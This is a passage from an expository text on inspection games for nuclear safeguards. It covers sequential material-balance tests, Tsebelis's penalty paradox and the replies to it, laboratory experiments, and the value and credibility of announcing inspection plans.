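The cumulative test can delay detection. If the test covers a year and the operator takes the material in January, the inspector learns of it in December at the earliest. In *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) studied an inspector who runs a separate test at the end of every period and raises an alarm as soon as one MUF exceeds its threshold.

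In Avenhaus and Frick's model, the inspector begins each new balance with a weighted average of the previous book and physical inventories, giving more weight to the more precise figure. This average makes successive MUF values independent, but part of a loss in one period shows up again in the next because the book inventory still includes the missing material. Avenhaus and Frick proved that the game has a unique saddle point. The best thresholds depend on the total false-alarm probability but not on M, so the inspector can set them without knowing how much the operator wants to divert.

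In the second part of their study, Avenhaus and Frick (1974) proved that a single inspection period always gives a higher overall detection probability than several periods tested separately. Their numerical case has a total flow variance of 63.26 kg² a year and an inventory variance of 0.013 kg². For M = 32 kg and α = 0.05, their formulas give the results below. The last column treats an undetected diversion as if it were found one period after the end of the year.

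| Periods per year | Detection probability | Expected time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 12.1 months |
| 2 | 0.97 | 7.3 months |
| 3 | 0.93 | 6.7 months |
| 4 | 0.88 | 6.8 months |
| 12 | 0.59 | 8.7 months |

More frequent tests at first shorten the expected time to detection. Beyond three periods, that time rises again because the inspector misses more diversions. Each test must use a stricter threshold to keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 0.05, while the operator divides the loss into smaller amounts.

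Avenhaus and Frick suggest that the inspector first set a minimum detection probability and then use as many periods as it allows. In this example, a minimum of 0.9 allows three. They expected plants to manage two to four physical inventories during the reference time anyway, for economic reasons. Frequent stocktaking does not itself lower the detection probability, since an inspector who takes stock every month can still test the cumulative MUF in December and detect the loss with probability 0.99.

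### An operator who can stop halfway

Testing after every period also lets the operator react to the results. If the first MUF comes out high by chance, an operator who has taken half of the material may decide that taking the rest is too risky. Avenhaus and Zamir included this choice in a two-period game.

In the first period, the operator takes an amount m, from zero to M. Both sides then see MUF_1, and the inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or continues. If the game continues, the operator either takes the remaining M − m or stops. Both sides see MUF_2, and the inspector decides again. Avenhaus and Zamir give the inspector an additional loss if the operator takes something in the first period and the inspector raises no alarm in that period. In their numerical work, this loss is d times m, with M set to 1.

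They proved that both sides use thresholds in every equilibrium. The inspector raises an alarm after the first period if MUF_1 exceeds a value c_1. In the second period, the inspector's threshold for MUF_2 is lower when MUF_1 was higher. The operator stops if MUF_1 is above a limit and otherwise takes the rest in the second period. That limit is higher for an operator who took more in the first period and so needs less in the second.

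When d is zero and the operator must carry out the whole plan, the inspector again uses the cumulative test in equilibrium. The inspector could raise an alarm after the first period but, in equilibrium, never does. Avenhaus and Zamir thus obtain the same test without assuming that the inspector must wait until the end.

The general game is much harder to solve. Its equilibrium conditions are four equations, and one of the unknowns is the probability distribution from which the operator draws m. Avenhaus and Zamir saw no hope of a closed-form solution. They showed that the operator cannot always take the same amount in the first period, and conjectured that the operator chooses at random between only two options: taking nothing in either period, or taking one particular amount m in the first. They then calculated equilibria of this kind numerically.

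In these equilibria, the operator never uses the option to stop halfway. If the operator stopped whenever MUF_1 was above some limit, the inspector would know that the second period could bring no further loss and would have no reason to delay an alarm. A first balance high enough to make the operator stop would therefore also trigger an alarm.

The next table comes from their calculations for a case in which each MUF has a standard deviation of M and the correlation between the two is −0.6. After any alarm, true or false, the operator loses 1.2 times what it would gain from an undetected diversion, and the inspector loses 0.6 times what it would lose from one. The last column gives the probability, calculated from m and c_1, that the first test detects a diversion.

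| d | m | c_1 | α | β | Caught in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.04 | 0.154 | 0.462 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.07 | 0.160 | 0.458 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 0.185 | 0.445 | 0.12 |

As early detection becomes more valuable, the inspector lowers the first threshold, so the operator postpones more of the diversion. The overall error probabilities hardly change. Even with d = 0.6, the first test catches only about one diversion in eight, because the operator takes only a third of the material before it, and most detections still come at the end. These balances are very imprecise, with a standard deviation as large as M, and the first test might catch more in a plant with better measurements.

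A heavier penalty for the operator can make an undetected diversion more likely. The penalty can restrain the operator even when detection is less likely, so the inspector raises fewer alarms. With d = 0.05 and the inspector's cost of an alarm at 0.8, Avenhaus and Zamir raised the operator's cost of an alarm from 0.4 to 2.8. The probability of a diversion fell from 0.87 to 0.54, but the probability that the inspector would miss a diversion if one occurred rose from 0.14 to 0.70. The probability of an undetected diversion therefore rose from 0.12 to 0.38. When the operator's cost was 6, it was slightly lower, at 0.35.

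Avenhaus and Zamir expected threshold strategies to remain optimal with more than two periods but did not prove it. They also conjectured that the cumulative test remains optimal in a longer game where the inspector may raise an alarm after any period and early detection has no value.

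## How often will an operator falsify when the inspection plan is not announced?

In most of the games so far, the operator was certain to falsify and the inspector took the false-alarm probability α as given. In practice, the operator can report honestly, and the inspector can change α by raising or lowering the alarm threshold. Their choices depend on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### What the outcomes are worth

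Avenhaus and Zamir describe the game with four outcomes. The first payoff in each cell goes to the inspector and the second to the operator.

| | Operator honest | Operator falsifies |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

Each side's payoffs are measured in units of the size of its payoff from an undetected falsification, so b = 4 means that the operator loses four times as much from being detected as it would gain from falsifying undetected. The two sides' units need not be comparable, because each side compares only its own payoffs.

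For the operator, the assumption is 0 < h < b. A false alarm causes an honest operator some trouble and harms its reputation, but being caught is worse. For the inspector, a and e both lie between 0 and 1, so undetected falsification is the worst outcome. In some versions of the model, e is also smaller than a, so the inspector loses more by catching a diversion than by raising a false alarm. The reason is that safeguards are meant to deter diversion, and a detected diversion means they failed, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. Another assumption behind the table is that an investigation follows every alarm and establishes the truth.

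The operator's expected payoff is −hα for honest reporting. For falsification it is

β − b(1 − β) = (1 + b)β − b

The inspector's expected payoff is −eα against an honest operator and −a − (1 − a)β against one who falsifies.

### Two games in one

The inspector can choose any statistical test, and the operator can choose whether to falsify and, if so, how to spread the falsification over the records. The game has many possible strategies, but it is manageable because the test and how the falsification is spread affect the payoffs only through α and β.

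An operator who falsifies always gains from a higher β, whether the penalty is small or large, and therefore uses the plan that is hardest to detect. For a given α, the inspector always gains from a lower β, whatever the values of a and e. Once α is fixed, the two sides are back in the zero-sum game over β, and the D-test and the variance-proportional plan solve it when the inspector re-measures every record. The solution for each α gives a curve β(α), the lowest non-detection probability that the inspector can guarantee. If every paired difference has the same σ and the errors are independent, the curve is

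β(α) = Φ(U(1 − α) − M/(σ√N))

It falls from 1 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1 and gets flatter along the way.

In the outer game, the inspector chooses α and the operator chooses q, the probability of falsifying. The payoffs b, h, a and e matter only in this game.

### Why neither side can be certain

If the operator never falsified, every alarm would be false and would lower the inspector's payoff by e, so the inspector's best reply would be never to raise one. But the operator could then falsify without risk and gain 1, so there is no equilibrium in which the operator never falsifies.

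If the operator is certain to falsify, the inspector does best to raise an alarm whatever the measurements show, because −a is better than −1. But if an alarm is certain, the operator would rather be accused falsely and lose h than be accused correctly and lose b. Certain falsification is therefore not an equilibrium either, but only because h is smaller than b. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a version in which the operator loses the same amount from every alarm, true or false. In that version, there is an equilibrium in which the operator always diverts and the inspector always raises an alarm, which they call open conflict.

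False alarms are what make honesty unstable. Avenhaus analyses a game without them, in which the inspector chooses only whether to verify and verification costs nothing. The operator is then honest in equilibrium if

β < b/(1 + b)

With b = 1, a detection probability just above one half is enough to deter falsification. The inspector loses nothing by verifying an honest operator, so it has no reason to stop. If verification can produce false alarms or costs money, the inspector has a reason to verify less once the operator is honest, unless an advance announcement rules that out.

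### Solving for α and q

In equilibrium the operator must be willing both to falsify and to report honestly, so the two must have the same expected payoff:

(1 + b)β(α\*) − b = −hα\*

which gives

β(α\*) = (b − hα\*)/(1 + b)

The right-hand side is a straight line that slopes gently downwards as α increases. The curve β(α) lies above this line at α = 0 and below it at α = 1. Since the curve is convex, the two cross exactly once. That crossing determines the inspector's α, although the equation does not contain the inspector's own payoffs, a and e.

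The operator's q must in turn make that α the inspector's best choice. The inspector's expected payoff is

−q[a + (1 − a)β(α)] − (1 − q)eα

Let β'(α) be the slope of the curve, which is negative. At the best α, a small change in the threshold must bring no gain, so

−q(1 − a)β'(α\*) = (1 − q)e

The left side is the benefit of a slightly stricter test, namely more falsifications caught, and the right side is its cost in extra false alarms. Solving for q gives

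q\* = e/(e − (1 − a)β'(α\*))

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that these values of α, β and q are the only equilibrium values, although more than one test or falsification plan may achieve them.

The 25-drum store provides an example. The operator needs to hide 10 kg, σ is 1 kg, and the inspector measures every drum, so M/(σ√N) = 10/5 = 2. Take h = e = 0.1 and a = 0.5, and let z be the alarm threshold for D in units of its standard deviation, 5 kg. Then α = 1 − Φ(z), β = Φ(z − 2) and

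β'(α) = −exp(2z − 2)

This slope is minus the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

With b = 1, the operator's condition is Φ(z − 2) = 0.5 − 0.05α. Its solution is z = 1.997, with α\* = 0.023 and β\* = 0.499. The likelihood ratio at the threshold is then exp(1.994) = 7.35, and

q\* = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5 × 7.35) = 0.027

The same steps for other penalties give these results:

| b | Alarm threshold | α\* | β\* | q\* | Probability of an undetected falsification |
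|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 kg | 0.060 | 0.33 | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 10.0 kg | 0.023 | 0.50 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 12.2 kg | 0.008 | 0.67 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 14.2 kg | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

A heavier penalty makes the inspector more lenient. At b = 4, the inspector ignores any discrepancy below 14.2 kg, even though only 10 kg would be missing if the operator falsified. The inspector would therefore catch only one falsification in five, but the operator still falsifies less often than at b = 1.

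A value of q\* such as 0.027 can be the probability with which a single operator randomly chooses to falsify, or the share of operators who falsify. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses the second reading for a large population in which people copy others who seem to be doing better instead of working out an equilibrium. The share of violators then rises or falls depending on how well they are doing.

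The inspector's payoffs strongly affect q\*. If the inspector's loss from a false alarm were 0.2 instead of 0.1, α\* would stay at 0.023 for b = 1, but q\* would almost double, to 0.052. The operator's loss from a false alarm, h, has little effect because false alarms are rare. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.5 changes α\* and q\* by less than 0.001 each.

Avenhaus and Zamir found the same pattern in their two-period game, where they assumed that the inspector loses the same amount from any alarm, true or false. Raising that loss from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the probability of a diversion from 0.06 to 0.84, while the false-alarm probability stayed close to 0.15. In this model, the operator exploits the inspector's greater reluctance to raise alarms by diverting more often, and the extra diversions make the inspector willing to keep using the same test rather than a more lenient one.

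The direction of the effects in the table is more reliable than the numbers, because the small values of q\* depend on the tails of the normal distribution. At b = 4, the threshold is 2.8 standard deviations from zero, where few inspectors have enough data to check the error model. If honest operators produced differences of that size twice as often as the normal distribution implies, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 instead of 40, and q\* would be 0.010 instead of 0.005.

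### Do heavier penalties reduce violations?

A heavier penalty reduces falsification in the example, but the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that in general it does not. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) treats crime as a game between criminals and the police, whereas earlier economic models treated it as one person's decision under risk. In those models the chance of being caught is fixed, so a heavier penalty must make crime less attractive. In the game, the police choose that chance and adjust it when the penalty changes.

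A simple version has an offender who gains g from a crime and pays p if caught, and an inspector who pays k for an inspection and receives a reward r for catching an offender. An inspection always uncovers a crime. As long as p exceeds g and r exceeds k, the equilibrium is

probability of a crime = k/r

probability of an inspection = g/p

The penalty p appears only in the second line. If it doubles, the inspector inspects half as often and the crime rate does not change. This is because the offender has to keep the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and p does not affect the inspector's payoff. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut calls this a strategic incentive effect. Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015) states the principle that one side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

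The payoff table for falsified records gives the same result if the inspector has no measurements. The inspector can then only raise an alarm at random, with the same probability whether the operator is honest or not. This makes β = 1 − α, with a constant slope of −1, and the two equations become

α\* = 1/(1 + b − h) and q\* = e/(1 + e − a)

In the example, raising b from 1 to 4 lowers the alarm probability from 0.53 to 0.20 but leaves q\* at 0.167, as Tsebelis claims.

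Measurements change this because they let the inspector adjust the threshold. When b rises, the inspector raises the threshold and moves to a steeper part of the curve, where the remaining alarms rest on much stronger evidence. If the operator still falsified as often as before, the inspector would gain on balance by also raising alarms on slightly weaker evidence and would want to lower the threshold, so q\* has to fall.

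One number does stay constant. By comparing the payoffs in the table, the inspector should raise an alarm when the probability of falsification, given the measurements, exceeds

e/(1 + e − a)

which is one sixth in the example. Without measurements, this probability is simply q, so q cannot change. With measurements, one sixth is the probability after the inspector has seen a value of D exactly at the threshold. The probability before any measurement is lower, and it becomes lower still as the threshold rises.

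The more informative the measurements, the more a heavier penalty reduces falsification:

| M/(σ√N) | q\* with b = 1 | q\* with b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |

In this equilibrium, better instruments lead to fewer false alarms and less falsification, but they hardly affect the detection probability. With b = 1, that probability stays near one half in every row, because that is where the operator is indifferent between falsifying and not.

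Measurement error alone does not make the penalty matter, however. Avenhaus also considers an inspector who can only choose whether to carry out a test with fixed error probabilities. By randomizing between inspecting and not inspecting, the inspector moves along a straight line from α = 0, β = 1 to the α and β of the test. The slope of that line is −(1 − β)/α, whatever the penalty. For the drum store with α fixed at 0.05, q\* is 0.015 both at b = 1 and at b = 4, and only the probability of an inspection changes, from 0.79 to 0.31. Tsebelis's result therefore holds if the inspector uses a fixed threshold and chooses whether to visit, but not if the inspector always visits and chooses how much discrepancy to tolerate.

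The equations also explain why a heavier penalty made undetected diversions more common in the two-period game. They give the same fall in the probability of a diversion, from 0.87 to 0.54, when applied to the same payoffs and the sum of the two balances. An alarm reduced the inspector's payoff by 0.8 in that game, whether or not it was justified, so the inspector raised one only when a diversion was at least 80 per cent probable. Diversions were therefore frequent even under the lighter penalty. Under the heavier penalty, their probability fell by less than half, while the probability of missing one rose fivefold.

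### Replies to Tsebelis

*Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) defends the result against critics with two richer models. The first lets each side be uncertain about the other, and the second gives the players more than two options. In both, a change in the penalty still affects the police and not the crime rate. The game of falsified records also has many options, but the difference arises because the inspector receives evidence of varying strength and can choose how much of it to require.

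Other objections concern who receives the penalty. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine. The equilibrium probability of a violation is then the cost of an inspection divided by the product of the detection probability and the sum of the violator's profit and the fine. If an inspection costs 3 and detects a violation with probability 0.8, and the violator's profit is 10, raising the fine from 20 to 50 halves the violation rate from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent. It also halves the inspection rate. Fare dodging in Munich was a game of this kind. The model fits safeguards poorly, because the IAEA does not profit when a state is penalized for a violation.

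Pradiptyo, in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's game with findings from studies conducted mainly in the United Kingdom and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. In the revised game, however, rewards for people who obey the law reduce offending more reliably than harsher punishment does. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading, arguing that the payoffs are not independent and that a mixed equilibrium does not determine how rational players act.

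*The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) separates the effect of a higher fine on a potential violator when the punisher's behaviour is fixed from the effect once the punisher has responded. When it is legally uncertain whether someone has broken a rule, higher fines may make people less willing to punish, which weakens deterrence.

The two effects can differ greatly, as the drum store shows. If b rose from 1 to 4 and the threshold stayed at 10 kg, falsifying would have an expected payoff of −1.5, compared with almost zero for honesty, so the operator would stop. Once the inspector raises the threshold to 14.2 kg, the operator is indifferent again and q\* is 0.005. The inspector's response undoes only part of the deterrence, whereas in Tsebelis's game it undoes all of it.

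### What players do in the laboratory

Field data cannot easily settle the question, because penalties, policing and crime all change together. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, note that some field studies find an effect of punishment and others do not. They describe an experiment with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig that tested the prediction directly.

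The participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz, so that they would have something of their own to lose. Half then played 30 rounds as inspectors and half as inspectees. In each round the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one inspectee and received 10 for uncovering a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one, to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of experience.

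The table compares the equilibrium with what participants did.

| | Low penalty (6) | High penalty (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted inspection rate | 83% | 20% |
| Observed inspection rate | lower than predicted | higher than predicted |
| Predicted theft rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed theft rate | higher than predicted | lower than predicted |

Inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis's argument predicts, but the drop was much smaller than in the equilibrium. Theft also fell, although the theory predicts no change. Both effects were statistically significant, and the penalty affected theft more than inspection. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same two findings for 196 participants in these roles, and adds that people learn slowly in inspection games.

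The two departures from equilibrium are consistent with each other. With the high penalty, theft loses money on average when inspectors check more than 20 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, a thief can expect to lose 5 points, so inspectees were right to steal less. The inspectors behaved oddly, since checking was no longer profitable once fewer than half of the inspectees were stealing. With the low penalty, they made the opposite mistake and inspected too little, even though thefts were common enough to make inspection profitable.

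Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this behaviour in simulations. In one model, players had a distorted view of what others were doing but responded to it correctly. In the other, randomness affected their decisions. They concluded that people have both weaknesses, and that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. This holds for their game but not for records checked with imperfect measurements, where a heavier penalty reduces falsification even among perfectly rational players. Inspectors in the experiment could not accuse an innocent person, so they had no alarm threshold to choose.

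One would also expect a poor fit in any such experiment, because each player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the options. A player who chooses the wrong mixture therefore loses nothing until the other side notices and responds. Participants had little financial reason to find the exact equilibrium, and 15 rounds with changing partners gave them little chance to notice one another's mistakes.

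Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who obey it. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and, surprisingly, that bonuses increase them. The reason is easiest to see if the authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses whenever it inspects. Let an inspection cost k, and let catching a violator be worth v to the authority, not counting the fine F. If B is the bonus, the authority is indifferent about inspecting when the violation rate is

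(k + B)/(v + F + B)

With k = 1 and v = 5, and neither fine nor bonus, the violation rate is 20 per cent. A fine of 5 lowers it to 10 per cent. A bonus of 5 instead raises it to 60 per cent, because the authority now dislikes inspecting honest people and inspects only when violations are common. Fines deterred violations in the experiment, which agrees with the direction of the prediction. But in this game, unlike in Tsebelis's, equilibrium play and ordinary caution would both lead fines to reduce violations.

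Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also studied a repeated version with employers and workers. The repetition makes it closer to safeguards, where inspectors return to the same plants year after year. Sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When employers could use them without inspecting, rewards worked better. Employers who could use both sanctions and rewards relied mainly on rewards, and the results closely resembled those of groups in which only rewards were available.

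## When does announcing the inspection plan deter falsification?

When b = 1 and the inspector keeps its plan secret, the operator of the 25-drum store falsifies with probability 0.027. If the inspector announces the same plan in advance and the operator believes it, that probability falls to zero. The threshold, the false-alarm probability and the detection probability do not change.

Without an announcement, the inspector keeps raising alarms only because some of them are justified. An inspector already committed to its threshold will raise them even if none are justified. The operator can then always be honest, provided that honesty leaves it at least as well off as falsifying.

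### Detection and deterrence

A plan deters falsification if the operator does at least as well by reporting honestly as by any falsification. This depends on the operator's gains and losses as well as on the detection probability, which depends on instruments, sample sizes and thresholds. Leaving false alarms aside, a plan that catches four falsifications in five does not deter an operator whose penalty is less than a quarter of the gain, while a plan that catches only one in five deters an operator whose penalty is more than four times the gain.

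The exact condition follows from the operator's two expected payoffs, −hα for honesty and (1 + b)β − b for falsification. Honesty pays at least as well if

(1 + b)β − b ≤ −hα

or, solved for β,

β ≤ (b − hα)/(1 + b)

Here β is the probability of missing the falsification that is hardest to detect, so the condition also covers all the others. A heavier penalty raises the limit on β, so the inspector can miss more and still deter falsification. False alarms lower the limit, because an operator who may be accused even when honest has less reason to be honest. In the drum store, with h = 0.1 and α = 0.023, they lower it only from 0.5 to 0.499.

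For b = 1, the operator compares these payoffs when it reads the announced threshold. The last column assumes that it then chooses the action with the higher payoff.

| Announced threshold | Operator's payoff if honest | Operator's payoff if it falsifies | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | −0.0055 | −0.31 | −0.0055 |
| 9.98 kg | −0.0023 | −0.0032 | −0.0023 |
| 10 kg | −0.0023 | 0 | −0.75 |
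| 12 kg | −0.0008 | 0.31 | −0.83 |

Any threshold below about 9.99 kg deters falsification. The inspector prefers the highest of these because it produces the fewest false alarms. At that threshold the two sides of the deterrence condition are equal. The same equation determined α\* in the unannounced game, so the inspector announces the threshold it would have used in secret.

### Why an indifferent operator complies

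At a threshold of 9.99 kg, the operator gets the same payoff from honesty as from falsification, and the game has an equilibrium only if the operator complies when indifferent. If it instead falsified with some probability, the inspector could announce 9.9 kg. The operator's payoff would then be about 0.014 higher from honesty than from falsification, and the extra false alarms would lower the inspector's payoff by only 0.0001. A threshold even closer to 9.99 kg would still deter falsification and lower the inspector's payoff by less, so the inspector would have no best choice. In practice, an inspector can announce a threshold slightly below 9.99 kg, so that deterrence doesn't depend on what the operator does when indifferent.

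The announcement is worth a good deal to the inspector. Without it, the inspector's expected payoff at b = 1 is

−0.027 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.499) − 0.973 × 0.1 × 0.023 = −0.022

With it, only the false alarms remain, and the payoff is −0.1 × 0.023 = −0.002. The operator gets −0.002 either way. For other penalties the inspector's payoffs are:

| b | Detection probability | Plan not announced | Plan announced |
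|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.046 | −0.0060 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.022 | −0.0023 |
| 2 | 0.33 | −0.010 | −0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.005 | −0.0002 |

The inspector gains most from announcing the plan when the penalty is light. It also needs to know less than in the unannounced game, where a and e strongly affected how often the operator falsified. With an announced plan, the operator's payoffs b and h determine the threshold, and a and e matter only for checking that deterrence is worthwhile.

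Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Michael Maschler introduced it in 1966, when researchers were studying how an inspector should use a limited number of visits under a nuclear test ban. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended it to inspections that continue over several periods and can produce false alarms. In this model, the inspector first announces which measurements will trigger an alarm in each period. The operator then chooses between honesty and a complete diversion plan, and neither side can change its mind later.

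If the payoffs do not depend on when an alarm comes, Avenhaus and Okada find that only the overall α and β matter, and the deterrence condition above applies. Since waiting does not change the payoffs and brings more data, the inspector need not raise an alarm before the last period. If timing does matter and the inspections go on indefinitely, the inspector can judge a test by the average time until an alarm when the operator is honest and when it falsifies records. Statisticians already use these averages to choose tests for other practical problems.

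Announcing the inspection plan deters falsification only if the inspector prefers honest records to catching false ones. Avenhaus and Okada build in this preference by assuming that the inspector loses less from a false alarm than from a detected violation. The inspectors in Rauhut and Junker's theft experiment had the opposite preference, because they earned points by uncovering thefts and lost none when thefts occurred. With the high penalty, an inspector who could commit to checking one inspectee in five would deter theft but lose 1 point per round. If the inspector announced a slightly lower rate, everyone would steal and the inspector would earn almost 1 point per round. An authority funded by fines may face a similar temptation.

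### What to publish and what to keep secret

An inspector can announce its sampling rate without revealing its sample. In the store with 200 cans of plutonium, an operator who needs 8 kg has to empty four cans. If the inspector announces that it will draw 32 cans at random, the operator faces a detection probability of 0.5, as the sample-size formula assumed. If the inspector publishes the serial numbers of the 32 cans, the operator can empty four of the others, and the detection probability falls to zero. Even publishing a list of 196 cans would not deter falsification, because the operator could empty the four that are not on it.

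The inspector can disclose the number of checks and the instruments as safely as the threshold of the D-test, because β already allows for the operator's best reply to them. The inspector must keep the draw secret until the operator can no longer change its records. The draw must also be truly random, which is harder to prove than a sample size. An operator can count the cans that the inspector measures, but cannot tell from one visit whether each can had the same chance of being selected.

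The same distinction applies to the dates of visits. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) considers an inspector with fewer inspections than periods and an operator who can see each visit. Take the smallest case, with two periods and one inspection, and suppose the operator's penalty equals its gain and the inspector's loss from a detected violation is half its loss from an undetected one. The inspector then visits in the first period with probability one third and otherwise waits for the second.

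Without commitment, the operator violates in the first period with probability two thirds, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.67. If the inspector commits to the same inspection probabilities, the operator acts legally in the first period. With probability one third, the inspector uses its only visit in that period, and the operator is then free to violate in the second, so the inspector's expected payoff is −0.33. Von Stengel shows that, for any number of periods and inspections, commitment keeps the operator honest only while inspections remain, so an inspector who wants to deter violations until the end must always keep a visit in reserve.

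Predictable dates can work where a violation leaves lasting traces. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study an authority that wants an agent to stay in compliance and report its own lapses. In the authority's best equilibria, regular inspections achieve the highest possible compliance, and the authority suspends them while the agent has a reported lapse. Compliance in this model is a lasting condition that depends on past effort, so the agent cannot produce it overnight just before an inspection. Similarly, a can with missing plutonium stays short until someone refills it. Announcing the day of a stocktaking therefore does much less harm than announcing which cans the inspector will measure, as long as the operator cannot borrow material for the day.

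### Will the inspector keep its word?

Suppose the announcement has worked, and both sides know the operator is honest. The inspector adds up the 25 differences and gets 12 kg. Under the announced rule it must raise an alarm, but it knows measurement error caused the discrepancy. The alarm will reduce its payoff by 0.1 and uncover nothing. The inspector would therefore prefer not to raise it, and an operator who foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement.

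*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*, requires the inspector to announce its strategy "in a credible way", according to the chapter's summary (1996). O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, doubts that governments can do this. In Maschler's model, a government must sometimes make an accusation it does not believe and risk losing a treaty it values. O'Neill argues that no sensible government will do so unless something forces it to, and that modellers should not assume commitment unless they can identify such a mechanism.

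Repeated visits might supply one. In the drum store with b = 1, the inspector gains 0.1 by ignoring an alarm. If this ruins its credibility, the two sides return to the unannounced equilibrium, which leaves the inspector 0.02 worse off on every later visit. An inspector that expects more than five further visits, and cares about each as much as the present one, should keep its word. International inspectors seem to meet this condition easily, since they return to the same plants for decades. But the operator can punish a broken promise only if it learns of it, and it may never see the inspector's measurements, on which the discrepancy depends. Publishing the threshold may achieve little unless the inspector also shares its results or someone else checks that it has followed its rule.

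*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) lists several reasons why an authority may fail to keep a promise. A court can enforce a promise only if the contract is clear and the court is impartial, and a promise to act with a certain probability is especially hard for a court to check. Political pressure may push a regulator to do whatever seems best after the event. Reputation helps, but relying on it may require further assumptions, such as the absence of large economic shocks.

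In that paper's model, a regulator limits a firm's pollution without knowing how cleanly the firm can produce. The firm reports how cleanly it can produce, and the regulator can check the report with a costly but error-free inspection. The firm may shut down if the limit is too strict. A regulator who can commit in advance to everything it will do inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a more generous limit. Such a reward is hard to promise credibly, because after the inspection the regulator would rather impose a stricter limit.

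Ahmadzadeh then removes one kind of commitment at a time. A regulator that can commit to limits but not to inspections can still make its inspections credible by binding itself to impose an impossibly strict limit whenever it skips an inspection it should have made. The firm would refuse to operate under that limit and the regulator would get nothing, so the regulator prefers to inspect. It therefore does as well as a regulator that has full commitment but may not randomize. A regulator that can commit only to inspections does the same or worse, because it may have to inspect some inefficient firms it would otherwise have excluded without inspecting them.

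A safeguards authority could similarly commit to keeping a material balance open until it has completed the announced checks and followed up every discrepancy above the threshold. If it skipped a check, it would have no conclusion to report. The analogy is imperfect because the regulator's inspections are error-free. The commitment ensures that the safeguards inspector does the work, but the inspector may still be tempted to explain away a discrepancy it believes to be an error.

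### Better verification, more doubtful evidence

Doubts about alarms grow as deterrence improves. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan, promised to keep ambiguous situations to a minimum when verifying arms control treaties. O'Neill used a small game to show that a better verification system can produce more ambiguous situations.

An observer in this game has an indicator that reads either guilty or innocent, and decides whether to accuse the other state. The observer gets 1 if the state complies and is not accused, 0 if it makes an accusation, and −1 if a violation goes unchallenged. The state gets 0 for complying and −1 for being caught. Its gain from an unchallenged violation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the state knows the amount.

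| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty reading after a violation | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Guilty reading after compliance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the state violates | 0.533 | 0.116 |
| Probability of a violation, given a guilty reading | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| Probability of a violation, given an innocent reading | 0.500 | 0.034 |

The improved indicator makes both kinds of error less often, yet its guilty readings leave the observer completely unsure. The reason is Bayes' rule, by which the observer combines the strength of the evidence with its earlier belief. A guilty reading is now 7.6 times as likely after a violation as after compliance, compared with 1.5 times before. But violations have become so rare that half of the guilty readings are still false. The observer is nevertheless better off. The stated payoffs imply that its expected payoff rises from zero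 to about 0.77. (O'Neill's own table lists 0.73 and 0.89, which do not follow from those payoffs, but the improvement has the same direction.)

O'Neill's example also shows the value of commitment. With the improved indicator but no commitment, the observer accuses the state after 62 per cent of guilty readings, and about one state in nine cheats. If the observer could bind itself to accuse after 66 per cent, no state would gain from cheating, and the observer's expected payoff would be 0.93. It would then have to make those accusations knowing that they were false.

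In a second example, a better indicator raises violations from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The probability of a guilty reading after compliance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while the probability after a violation rises only from 0.44 to 0.46. To benefit from the lower error rate, the observer accuses after fewer than one in 200 innocent readings, compared with about one in 20 before. False accusations fall from 24 to 10 per cent of compliant cases, but the chance of catching a violation also falls, from 0.467 to 0.462. O'Neill finds that both sides prefer the new system.

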